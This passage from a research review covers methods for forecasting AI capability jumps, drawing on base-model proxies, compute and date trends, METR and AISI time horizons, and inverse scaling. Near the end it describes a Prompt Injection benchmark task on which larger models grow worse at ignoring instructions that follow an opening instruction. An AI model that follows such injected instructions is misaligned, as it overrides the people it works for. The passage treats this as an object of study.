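Base models, which have had only their initial training, often cannot operate an agent's tools. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) ran six of them on SWE-bench Verified, and five solved none of the tasks. The sixth solved 20.2%, but after further training its family ranked fourth of the six.

The researchers, most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, therefore started base models near the end of a successful run by a frontier model. They replayed the run and searched for the first edit that made the software's tests pass. A base model then received everything up to that edit. They measured the log-probability it gave to the edit, whether it could pick the edit out of four options, and whether any of 32 attempts from that point succeeded. They compared ten base models with the trained versions that developers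 later released:

| Measure on the base model | Rank correlation with the trained model's SWE-bench Verified score |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the successful edit | 0.96 |
| Success in any of 32 attempts | 0.95 |
| Choosing the edit from four options | 0.87 |
| RepoBench, the best ordinary coding test | 0.83 |
| HumanEval | −0.39 |

These are strong results for choosing which base model to develop, though ten models are few and each developer used its own training methods. When Yu and colleagues gave three of the base models identical further training, the order stayed the same. But the measures rank models without predicting a score or a date. The successful runs came from 2026 models such as Claude Opus 5, and at least two of the base models dated from 2025, so their developers could not have used these runs at the time.

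Too much help can hide differences between models. On runs from SWE-bench Verified itself, the rank correlation was 0.99 with 16 attempts but fell to 0.91 with 32, as the best models approached the maximum score and two of them tied. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) has base models take over much earlier, after a few opening steps that researchers have checked to confirm they don't reveal the solution. A forecaster could try several handover points between these extremes and treat the share of the run already completed as the hint level. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful run like this, but they have tested their formula only on tasks that a model answers in one turn.

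## Comparing the proxies with forecasts from compute, dates and other benchmarks

Worked solutions, replayed runs and thousands of repeated attempts take more resources than looking up published benchmark scores. They are worth using only if they forecast better than simpler methods. Those methods extrapolate scores against training compute or release dates, or predict them from a model's general ability as measured by other benchmarks.

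### What the cheaper forecasts need

A forecast from compute fits an S-shaped curve to scores plotted against the logarithm of training compute. It works best on a model ladder, where compute is the main difference between models. Across families it can go badly wrong, as these figures collected by Ruan and colleagues show:

| Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
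| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10²² | 57.9% | 49.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 43.8% | 12.8% |
| BLOOM (176 billion parameters) | 3.9 × 10²³ | 30.9% | 12.2% |

Phi-2, which was trained partly on synthetic text, easily beats BLOOM on both tests with a seventeenth of the compute. Most developers of frontier models also no longer publish how much compute they use.

A forecast from release dates needs only dates and scores. The date stands in for everything that improves over time, including compute, data and training methods, so the forecast fails if the pace of improvement changes.

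Researchers usually build a general ability score with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. This sum is the first component, and each later component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. With 77 models and eight benchmarks, Ruan and colleagues found that the first component captured nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%. Another general measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

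Forecasters can estimate a model's compute or release date years ahead, but they can measure its general ability only once the model exists, which limits the use of either score for early warning.

### Predicting jumps on four BIG-Bench tasks

Ruan and colleagues predicted scores on a new task from the three components, S₁ to S₃:

score = h × σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

Here σ is the S-shaped curve, α and the β values are fitted, and h is between 0.8 and 1. Within a model family, the components rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, but the formula assumes that models with equal ability get equal scores.

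They tested the formula on four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. The cut-off was 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs for unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, and 2.1 × 10²² FLOPs for three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the two arithmetic tasks, they also removed GSM8K from the ability score, because it may test the same arithmetic.

The formula predicted the stronger models' scores accurately on all four tasks. Its mean squared error was much lower than that of a curve based on training compute, and a curve based on parameter count did worse still. The advantage did not depend much on the cut-off. Ruan and colleagues varied the cut-off to put between 5% and 60% of the models in the test set, splitting them by compute or by score on the task. The three components had a lower overall error than compute or size in seven of the eight combinations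 of task and splitting method. On a further task, transliterating words into the phonetic alphabet, the formula predicted a rise but not its shape.

This test is harder than most because the models used for fitting were often only slightly above chance. But once some models score even slightly above chance, the curve has a slope to fit, and the formula assumes that scores will eventually reach at least 80%. Ruan and colleagues later tried the method on three harder benchmarks and had to raise the cut-off to include enough models with non-trivial scores. They skipped two other benchmarks because no existing open model did well enough on them.

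The comparison with compute is also uneven. To predict a large model's subtraction score, the formula uses that model's actual results on the other benchmarks. The compute curve uses only the model's training compute, which its developer knew before training. A fair comparison would first predict the large model's general ability from smaller models in its family, then use that prediction to estimate its subtraction score. The published errors don't include the error from that first step.

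The later check on 20 newer models has the same limitation, because each prediction could be made only after the new model's other scores were known. The models came from eight families and included Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model in the original fit. The registered formulas predicted scores on the four tasks well. Their predictions were somewhat off on GSM8K when models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, but were still better than predictions from compute. This is good evidence that the relationship between abilities carries over to new families.

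### GPT-4's scores as an agent

Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that require a model to act over many turns. They held out the top scorers, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard, and fitted their formula to the remaining models. Those models scored more than 10 points lower, and the formula predicted the held-out scores accurately.

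Programming ability had a large weight in both forecasts. GPT-4 had already shown a large improvement on ordinary benchmarks, scoring 87% on HumanEval and 86% on MMLU, against 77% and 70% for GPT-3.5. A tester with those results could have estimated its agent scores without building and running the agents, which saves work and might reveal an ability that nobody had thought to test. But the forecast was possible only after OpenAI had trained GPT-4. Two benchmarks with three held-out results are also too few to estimate a typical error.

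### Thirty-eight models sorted by date

Pimpale and colleagues compared the predictors more directly, using the 38 models and three expanding time splits described earlier. They first predicted the later models' scores on six benchmarks from those models' actual compute, date, Elo rating or first principal component. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large misses.

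| Predictor | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 6.8 |
| Elo rating | 8.0 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

General ability was the best predictor, as in Ruan and colleagues' tests. Pimpale and colleagues then ran complete forecasts from compute or a date alone. They scored these on frontier models, meaning those that no earlier or smaller model had beaten.

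| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the benchmark score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was the worst predictor in the first test, but the two best forecasts in the second test started from it. One likely reason is that developers release small and large models at the same time, so the date is a poor predictor of a typical model's performance. The best available model improves more regularly over time.

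Adding a general ability score reduced the date forecast's error by about a third. It helped the compute forecast only slightly, and the Elo rating made that forecast much worse. These differences are uncertain because there were few frontier models and some of the test periods lasted only two months. None of the six methods simply predicted no change, which can be hard to beat over two months. The benchmarks were general tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, so the results apply more to steady improvement than to jumps.

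### Scoring the forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues used the date and the Elo rating to forecast three agent benchmarks, because frontier models had Elo ratings but often lacked the benchmark scores needed for a principal component. They tested 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. They had scores for eight models on RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts on machine-learning research tasks. They made separate forecasts for their own simple set-up and the best public set-ups.

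| Benchmark | Set-up | Forecast for January 2026 | Score reached by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Best public | 87% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Simple | 54% | About 74% |
| Cybench | Best public | 66% | 76.5% with ten attempts |
| Cybench | Simple | 55% | No like-for-like score |
| RE-Bench | Simple | 0.73 | No like-for-like score |

Anthropic reported the 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast was about 6 points too high, or 4 points if one uses the 85% in the paper's introduction. Six points is roughly three months of progress on the forecast's own curve. That is a good result for a forecast made about a year ahead.

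The forecast for simple set-ups was about 20 points too low. The same model solved about 74% of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal public set-up that gives the model little more than a command line. Pimpale and colleagues used a different simple set-up, but the difference is unlikely to account for 20 points. They had expected elaborate set-ups to add 33 points, but the actual gain was about 7. Newer models had learned to plan, test and retry for themselves, so they may no longer have needed much of what elaborate set-ups provide. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might prove too low because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

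The Cybench result is less clear. Anthropic's 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the share of challenges solved in at least one of ten attempts, so it does not prove that 66% was too low for a single attempt.

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches the human experts. The forecast date for reaching that score was about December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Almost any outcome would fall within that interval, so a developer could have learned little from the forecast about when to prepare, even if it was correct.

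### Averages are easier to predict than single abilities

Two earlier studies that Pimpale and colleagues build on help explain why broad forecasts often look better than forecasts of particular abilities. *Extrapolating GPT-N Performance* (Finnveden, 2020) used GPT-3's results to project how later models would do on established language benchmarks, including SuperGLUE, which is itself a collection of tasks. *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) extrapolated both combined and individual task scores across a tenfold increase in compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the harder BIG-Bench tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

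Averaging across tasks can hide jumps completely. Suppose ten tasks each go from 0 to 100% in a single doubling of compute, but each at a different doubling. The average rises by 10 points with each doubling, so a straight line predicts it perfectly but doesn't show which task will jump next.

Ruan and colleagues found something similar on BIG-Bench Hard, where training compute predicted the four separate tasks poorly but the average over all the tasks reasonably well. They suggest that averaging removes much of the noise. For a developer worried about one dangerous ability, the 18-point error is therefore the more relevant of Owen's two figures.

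### When later models need less compute

A compute forecast can also fail because developers find better ways to use the same compute. To test this, Zhang and colleagues defined the best attainable score at each level of compute as a limit that 98% of models should score below. They used this limit instead of the highest score because one suspicious model can distort the highest score. One version of Llama-3.2-1B, for example, scored 48% on the hardest problems in MATH, while the next-best version scored 8%.

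In three tests on successive periods between mid-2024 and early 2025, the share of later models below the limit was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98% on four of the six benchmarks. More later models than intended exceeded the limit in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in following instructions. The limits also held on most tasks for another 2,400 models, some released as late as March 2026, with mathematics again the main exception.

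These results are reassuring about stability, but Zhang and colleagues checked later models only within the range of compute they had already seen, so they did not test extrapolation to larger amounts. Knowing a model's compute also helped only moderately. The share of models below the limit was off by an average of 2.2 points with the S-shaped curve, compared with 3.6 points with a flat line that ignored compute.

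The change in mathematics was large enough to count as a capability jump. In a separate statistical model based on size and date, the limit for 13-billion-parameter models on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the limit rose from 15% to 52%. Developers may have trained the later models on more text, so compute was not necessarily constant. But a forecaster who looked only at model size would have expected no change.

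Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives a plausible reason why mathematics moved most. It finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically. This makes both fields well suited to reinforcement learning. A forecaster might therefore trust an old compute curve less for tasks with automatically checkable answers.

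### Trends in the length of tasks

Many recent forecasts use a trend in task length. The research non-profit METR times human experts on software tasks and fits a curve to each model's chance of success as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Task length measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the model works on it.

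The method has one important advantage over extrapolating a single benchmark, which is that forecasters can apply it to tasks no model has completed. If an expert needs 20 hours for such a task, a forecaster can estimate when the trend will reach 20 hours.

The trend's pace has changed, however. The estimates below cover different tasks, and some use an 80% success rate instead of 50%, so changes over time are more informative than differences between organisations. The last column shows one year's growth at a constant doubling time.

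| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Software, 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cybersecurity | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cybersecurity, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| METR, November 2026 | Mostly software | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

To check whether its February estimate depended on any single model, AISI left out each one in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This stability gave little assurance that the pace would hold, since the next two models AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both the old trend and the new one.

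AISI could not measure exactly how far ahead the two models were. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI therefore left open whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

METR's latest figures extend the test to November 2026. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. At the original doubling time of seven months, from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public models had reached up to 27 hours by then. The old trend would not have reached 27 hours until about December 2027, so a forecaster relying on it would have been about 13 months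 late. The comparison is rough because the 27-hour figure comes from a newer and harder set of tasks.

Forecasters who noticed the faster pace did better. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post from early 2026, describes a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but the forecaster went higher because progress seemed to be speeding up. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, which made the forecast look too low. But the November figure of 27 hours is close to the forecast's median, though again the tasks had changed.

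### What a time horizon leaves out

A time horizon is an average over many tasks, so like other averages it can hide differences between them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who knew only a task's length could not have predicted which group the task would be in.

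The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Once models can do 3-minute tasks, they may soon do 30-minute ones, so the trend will seem to speed up even if their underlying ability is improving at a constant rate.

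Measurement gets harder as tasks get longer. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the others. By May 2026, it considered measurements above 16 hours on that set unreliable.

AISI's 20-hour simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", shows how much the choice of trend can matter. Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026. At the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI calculated from METR's data, the horizon would reach 20 hours in about May 2026, the month AISI reported the first completion rate above 50%.

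AISI's own cybersecurity trend, which might seem more relevant, gives a much later date. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. If that horizon doubled every 4.7 months, it would not reach 20 hours until early 2028. Much of the difference comes from the trend's higher required success rate and its limit of 2.5 million tokens, compared with 100 million for the simulated attack. Both calculations use reasonable published numbers, and there was no way to tell which to trust before the outcome was known. The first may have been right by luck, since it applies a trend in software tasks to a single cyberattack.

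### Where a proxy has beaten a cheaper forecast

Several of the studies described earlier compared a continuous proxy with a simpler forecast on the same models:

| Proxy and study | Cheaper forecast | Error with the proxy | Error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the right answer (Bhagia and colleagues) | Curve in model size and training tokens | 6.1% | 7.1% |
| Loss on the right answer (Krajewski and colleagues) | Curve in compute | 6.4% to 6.7% | 2.0% |
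| Predictions along expert solutions (*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*) | Curve in training steps | 2.4 points | 5.5 points |
| Hints from a teacher model (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Curve in compute | Under 3 points | 13 points |

The percentages are relative errors and the points are percentage points of the test score, so comparisons are valid only between the last two columns of the same row. In Schaeffer and colleagues' 2025 study of Pythia, compute and the probability of a reference solution gave almost equally accurate forecasts.

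When scores are already rising, a proxy may therefore add little to a forecast or even make it worse. Forecasts from compute are strong in that case, especially on a model ladder. The hint experiment is the best evidence that a proxy can add information while small models still score near zero, because the compute curve had almost nothing to fit.

When every earlier model scores zero on a task, curves fitted to compute or release date give no basis for predicting when scores will rise. A general ability score has the same problem, because the forecaster has no data on how much general ability the task requires. This is the main reason to expect continuous proxies to be useful before a jump, even though simpler methods often forecast better afterwards.

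None of these studies compared a proxy with a general ability score on a task that all the earlier models failed. On a single ladder, general ability rises almost in step with compute, so the result would probably be close to that of the comparison with compute. The missing comparison matters more for models from different developers, where general ability predicts scores much better than compute does. On the Qwen and Gemma models, van Adrichem and colleagues compared hints only with curves in model size.

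There is even less evidence on resampled pass rates and partial credit. OpenAI published no rival forecast alongside its prediction of GPT-4's pass rates. AISI has both step counts and time horizons for some of the same models, but has not published a comparison of how early each would have pointed to the first completed attack.

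## Abilities the proxies missed and alarms that proved false

Forecasts can fail for several reasons that an average error does not show. The proxy may get worse before the ability arrives, two runs of the same training recipe may end with different abilities, or developers may change the recipe after the cut-off. A proxy can also improve without the ability ever appearing. In most of the documented cases, a tester with only the earlier models could have found some sign that the forecast might fail.

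### Scores that fall before they rise

In Hindsight Neglect, a multiple-choice task, the model reads about a bet and its outcome and judges whether the person was right to take it. The correct answer depends on the bet's expected value, which is its average result over many repetitions. The solved examples in the prompt are misleading because every good bet in them wins and every bad one loses. The final question breaks this pattern, for instance with a bad bet that wins, so a model that has picked up the rule "winners were right to bet" answers incorrectly.

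Hindsight Neglect comes from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) chose 11 winners from 99 entries, using models trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. For ten of the winners, including Hindsight Neglect, they measured a continuous proxy, the log-probability of the right option relative to the other options, and it got worse with scale. Using a continuous measure did not prevent a false alarm, because the models really were getting worse at the task.

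OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the decline on Hindsight Neglect, and cited this as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have given the wrong direction of change. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) describes similar reversals on six of the 11 tasks.

A score below chance is the sign to look for, because a model that knows nothing about a task should do about as well as guessing, and one that does clearly worse must be following a wrong rule. Another of the winning tasks, NeQA, inserts "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions. Small models guess. Somewhat larger ones already have most of the skill the task needs, but they do worse than guessing because they answer the question as if the "not" were missing.

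However, this sign does not show when a reversal will happen, and five of the 11 tasks showed none in that study. A tester can learn a little more by changing the prompt. Adding a single solved example made all the declining curves flat or U-shaped, so the decline depended partly on how the researchers asked the question.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

An average score can stay flat while scores on some questions rise and others fall. Du and colleagues saw no sign of improvement on MMLU until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, but they averaged across all questions. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, separated the questions by difficulty. They tested 56 models and scored each question as −(1 − p)², where p is the relative probability of the right option. A perfect answer scores 0, and an even guess among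 four options scores −0.56.

They measured a question's difficulty by its average score among models below the jump. On the hardest questions, scores fell with scale and then rose. On the easiest, they rose, fell and rose again. For a long stretch the two trends roughly cancelled, and the overall score began to climb at about the point where the easy questions stopped getting worse. Two of their MMLU examples show the pattern in the Pythia models:

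| Parameters | Probability of "chocolate" as the product of cacao seeds (easy) | Probability of 7 as the most questions out of 35 one can miss and still score 80% (hard) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 160 million | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| 1 billion | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Wu and Lo picked these questions because they fit the pattern. They suggest that hard questions often contain a distraction, as in NeQA. One hard question asks where heat "doesn't" flow. Small models assigned a probability of 0.29 to the answer that would be right without the negation and 0.18 to the correct answer. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest that medium-sized models overfit, meaning the models learn accidental features of their training data.

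The sorting method may create part of the pattern. Wu and Lo ranked the questions using many of the same models whose scores they then plotted. If medium-sized models only became more confident, without learning anything, their scores would rise on questions they happened to get right and fall on the rest. The same procedure did not produce the pattern on three tasks with steady improvement, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. A tester could check it by sorting the questions with half of the small models and plotting the scores of the other half.

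Wu and Lo forecast the jump with a method they call Slice-and-Sandwich. They split the questions into easy, medium and hard groups and set the medium group aside. Using only models below the jump, they fitted a fifth-degree polynomial in the logarithm of compute to the easy group's scores and a parabola to the hard group's. They then extended both curves, averaged them, and converted the average into accuracy with a straight line fitted to the same models.

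The cut-offs were about 3 × 10²² FLOPs for MMLU, 6 × 10²² for arithmetic and 2 × 10²³ for questions in Persian. On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise, which an ordinary S-shaped curve missed. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve came fairly close but missed the acceleration. On a BIG-Bench task about analogies, where accuracy had been falling slightly, the S-shaped curve predicted no change, while Slice-and-Sandwich predicted a rise that was somewhat too large. Wu and Lo show these forecasts only as plots, without error figures.

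The method depends heavily on choices that a forecaster would have to make before seeing the jump. When Wu and Lo lowered the MMLU cut-off to 2 × 10²² FLOPs, the fifth-degree forecast failed, yet it worked again at 1.3 × 10²². A third-degree curve was more stable on MMLU but too flat on the Persian questions. Wu and Lo located each jump by eye on the complete curve, so every forecast starts just before a rise. A parabola that has dipped must eventually turn upwards, so the method could predict success on hard questions that models never learn to answer. Wu and Lo did not forecast any task on which models stayed at chance.

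Splitting questions by difficulty is still a simple way to look for hidden changes in performance, provided the tester uses relative probability. Accuracy on the hardest groups stayed close to zero, which hid their recovery, and the decline on arithmetic and the Persian questions did not show up in raw probability. Nobody has an equally good measure for written answers. On unscrambling words, Wu and Lo found that token edit distance barely separated easy questions from hard ones and tracked exact match poorly.

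### Identical recipes with different results

A forecast can also miss because the outcome depends partly on chance. Each training run starts from random parameter values and processes its data in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size, varying only the seed. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group.

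The most common score jumped at a particular size, but the average rose more smoothly. For the most part, so did the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs. This invented example, in which unsuccessful runs score zero, shows how both can happen:

| Relative compute | Share of runs with the ability | Score of those runs | Average over all runs | Median run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
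| 1 | 10% | 80% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 85% | 34% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 90% | 54% | 90% |
| 8 | 90% | 95% | 86% | 95% |

A developer usually trains a frontier model only once. In the second row, a forecaster who correctly predicts the average score of 34% will still be 34 points too high if the run fails and 51 points too low if it succeeds. A more useful forecast would give a 40% chance of a model that scores 85% and a 60% chance of one that scores 0%. A retrospective test with one model at each size cannot show whether a forecast missed because the proxy was bad or because the run was unlucky.

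Zhao and colleagues also tested real language models without pretraining dozens of them. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomly reset the last attention layer and output layer of each, and trained the copies further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, one group of copies scored near zero on MMLU because they had not learned the answer format. The others reached at least 25%, the score for guessing. With the same mix, copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored around or above that level. The split among the smaller copies therefore came mainly from whether they had learned the answer format, and less from differences in knowledge.

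The copies also split into separate groups on a continuous proxy, their loss on the right answers, while their losses on the training text formed a single group. When questions made up only 5% of the training mix, most copies scored near zero, but their losses on the right answers already showed groups that were not visible in accuracy.

A tester can look for this kind of separation by training several copies of a small model and plotting each result instead of the average. In the addition experiment, the first successful runs appeared at a smaller size than the one at which most runs succeeded. If one run in ten gains the ability, a tester needs 29 copies for a 95% chance of at least one success. Fewer copies can still help, as they did when van Adrichem and colleagues used several runs per size in their forecasts on Delphi.

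Results from individual training runs can also explain an apparent decline. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. These models were small or partly reset, however, and can't be used to estimate how often full-scale training runs split into successes and failures in this way.

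### Changes in how developers train models

Even a well-measured trend may not hold for models trained differently. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, roughly when developers began to report adding instructions, question formats and similar material to pretraining. At equal compute, the newer models scored on average 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. A forecaster who relied on the older models' curve would have expected models to reach these scores later than they did.

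The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap between old and new models shrank to half a point on both tests. Fine-tuning only the older models reproduced a gap of about the original size. Both results suggest that the newer models were better prepared for these tasks and gained little else from the same compute.

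Preparation also moved the jump. These figures are for the older models on MMLU, at successive points in fine-tuning:

| Task examples seen | Compute at which scores leave chance (FLOPs) | Variation in accuracy explained by a straight line in log compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

The jump appeared at 23 times less compute even though the metric stayed the same. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score did not shift the jump.

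A tester could have noticed this sensitivity before the newer models came out by briefly fine-tuning an old model. If a few thousand examples lift it well above chance, the timing of the jump depends on what developers put into training, so compute alone will not predict it. Changing the test's format gives a similar clue. The gap between old and new models nearly vanished when the researchers scored MMLU by the probability of each answer's text instead of asking for a letter. They also turned two other benchmarks into letter-choice tests, and gaps of 11 and 12 points appeared.

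A larger change came in late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. Forecasts fitted to older models then proved too low for mathematics and for agents with simple set-ups. A model can also change while keeping the same name, as Claude Mythos Preview did before it finished "Cooling Tower".

Forecasting across such a stage may be possible once small models have been through it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, where they could control every stage and check every move. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and used reinforcement learning to improve them on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. From 36 such runs, they fitted

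score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, in FLOPs. The first term, f, is the score when C is 10²⁰, and it depends only on the pretraining loss L. The second, g, is the gain from each tenfold increase in C, and it grows with the number of parameters N and especially with the number of pretraining tokens T.

To test the formula, Shen and colleagues left out all the runs of one model size, refitted everything on the other sizes, and predicted the missing scores. The score is the percentage of medium-difficulty puzzles solved in one attempt.

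| Size left out | Typical error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 20 million parameters | 1.3 |
| 50 million | 1.6 |
| 200 million | 1.7 |
| 680 million | 4.8 |

The last row is the closest to a real forecast, because the predicted models were larger than any in the fit. Its error is about three times the errors in the other rows, and Shen and colleagues treat it as their best estimate of the error at larger scale. The formula also predicted four runs at two other sizes, 32 and 410 million parameters, with an overall error of 2.3 points and errors above 3 points at 410 million. A 1-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics showed the same relationship between pretraining loss and later scores, but that check included no predictions for a size left out of the fit.

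These errors are small, which partly counters the objection that reinforcement learning makes pretraining results useless for forecasting. But the fit requires models that have already had the same reinforcement learning, and a forecaster in 2023 had no such runs from the reasoning models that came a year later. The scores also leave out the hardest puzzles, which the models rarely solved, so the study did not test a jump from zero.

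On those hardest puzzles, the model's probabilities before reinforcement learning could be a poor guide to later success. Training sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, and sometimes made a wrong move more likely instead. A tester who expects a new training stage could run a short version of it on small models and check whether it changes how those models rank their answers.

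### Signals with no ability behind them

To count false alarms, Howe trained some very small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) that could not learn induction. Induction means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, if "Ada Brook" has already appeared and "Ada" appears again, a model capable of induction predicts "Brook". Before a model can do this, it usually forms a previous-token head, an internal component that carries information from each token to the next.

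Howe trained 30 two-layer models with different seeds on an artificial language, and all of them learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Another 15 models could not learn it. Ten trained on text without the repetition that makes induction useful, and five had only one layer, which is too few. The next table compares three possible warnings.

| Signal | Rank correlation with the time of arrival | Median lead |
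|---|---|---|
| Training loss falls below the best threshold, chosen in hindsight | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| A previous-token head forms | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Copying improves gradually | −0.03 | No timing information |

Training loss ranked the runs as well as the internal precursor did, but it mostly signalled the jump as it was happening, and in at least one run it did so 25 steps too late. The precursor signalled the jump about 15% of the training run in advance. Early improvement in copying did not predict when the jump would come, even though it measures the behaviour itself.

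The precursor raised no false alarms on the ten models trained without repetition. Howe suspected that this was because a previous-token head had no use in that language except for induction. To test this, Howe designed a second language in which the previous token helps determine the next one, so the head is useful even without induction. The precursor then raised false alarms on all ten runs trained without repetition.

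The precursor also served another purpose, so it was not a reliable warning on its own. Howe therefore required two signals at the same check, a previous-token head and some improvement in copying. The combined rule raised no alarm on the ten blocked runs in the trap language and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps on ten runs that did learn induction. The improvement in copying was useless for timing on its own, but it helped to rule out models that were not learning the ability. Across all the experiments, the appropriate rule raised no false alarms on 33 blocked runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

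Lead times varied with the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update, made the gap between the alarm and the ability 2.3 times as long. The alarm's relative timing was steadier. Over 80 runs, it typically came 84% of the way to the point where the ability appeared, and a rule based on this proportion was correct on all five runs of a new test with its settings fixed in advance.

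Reducing false alarms can also make a signal less reliable when the training method changes. In separate experiments, Howe studied networks that memorise their training data and only much later learn the general rule. The forecaster that best controlled false alarms gave 10,400 steps of warning under ordinary training, but none after the training method changed. A simpler signal still worked after the change but was more prone to false alarms.

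All the precise lead times and false-alarm counts for language models concern one ability, induction, in very small models, nearly all with two layers. Howe also found previous-token heads forming before induction in three public model families, but public releases do not include blocked runs. Researchers knew the precursor of induction in advance, but they do not know the precursors of most abilities that developers worry about.

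False alarms can also occur with larger language models. In Prompt Injection, another of McKenzie and colleagues' tasks, the model must obey an opening instruction to ignore any instructions that follow. Performance first improved with scale, then got worse. A forecaster who saw only the first part of the curve would have expected the ability to keep improving.

### Why published tests understate misses

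Almost all published tests start from abilities that have already appeared, and researchers usually choose jumps that they can study in small models. OpenAI, Ruan and colleagues, and Krajewski and colleagues all left out problems, benchmarks or runs on which models had too little measurable success. A proxy is most likely to miss a jump when small models show no measurable progress, so tests that exclude these cases are poorly suited to counting misses.

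In a hypothetical example, 100 abilities jump, but small models show enough progress to test the proxy on only 40 of them. If the proxy signals 36 of those 40 jumps, the published miss rate is 10%. If it also gives no signal for the other 60, the true miss rate is 64%.

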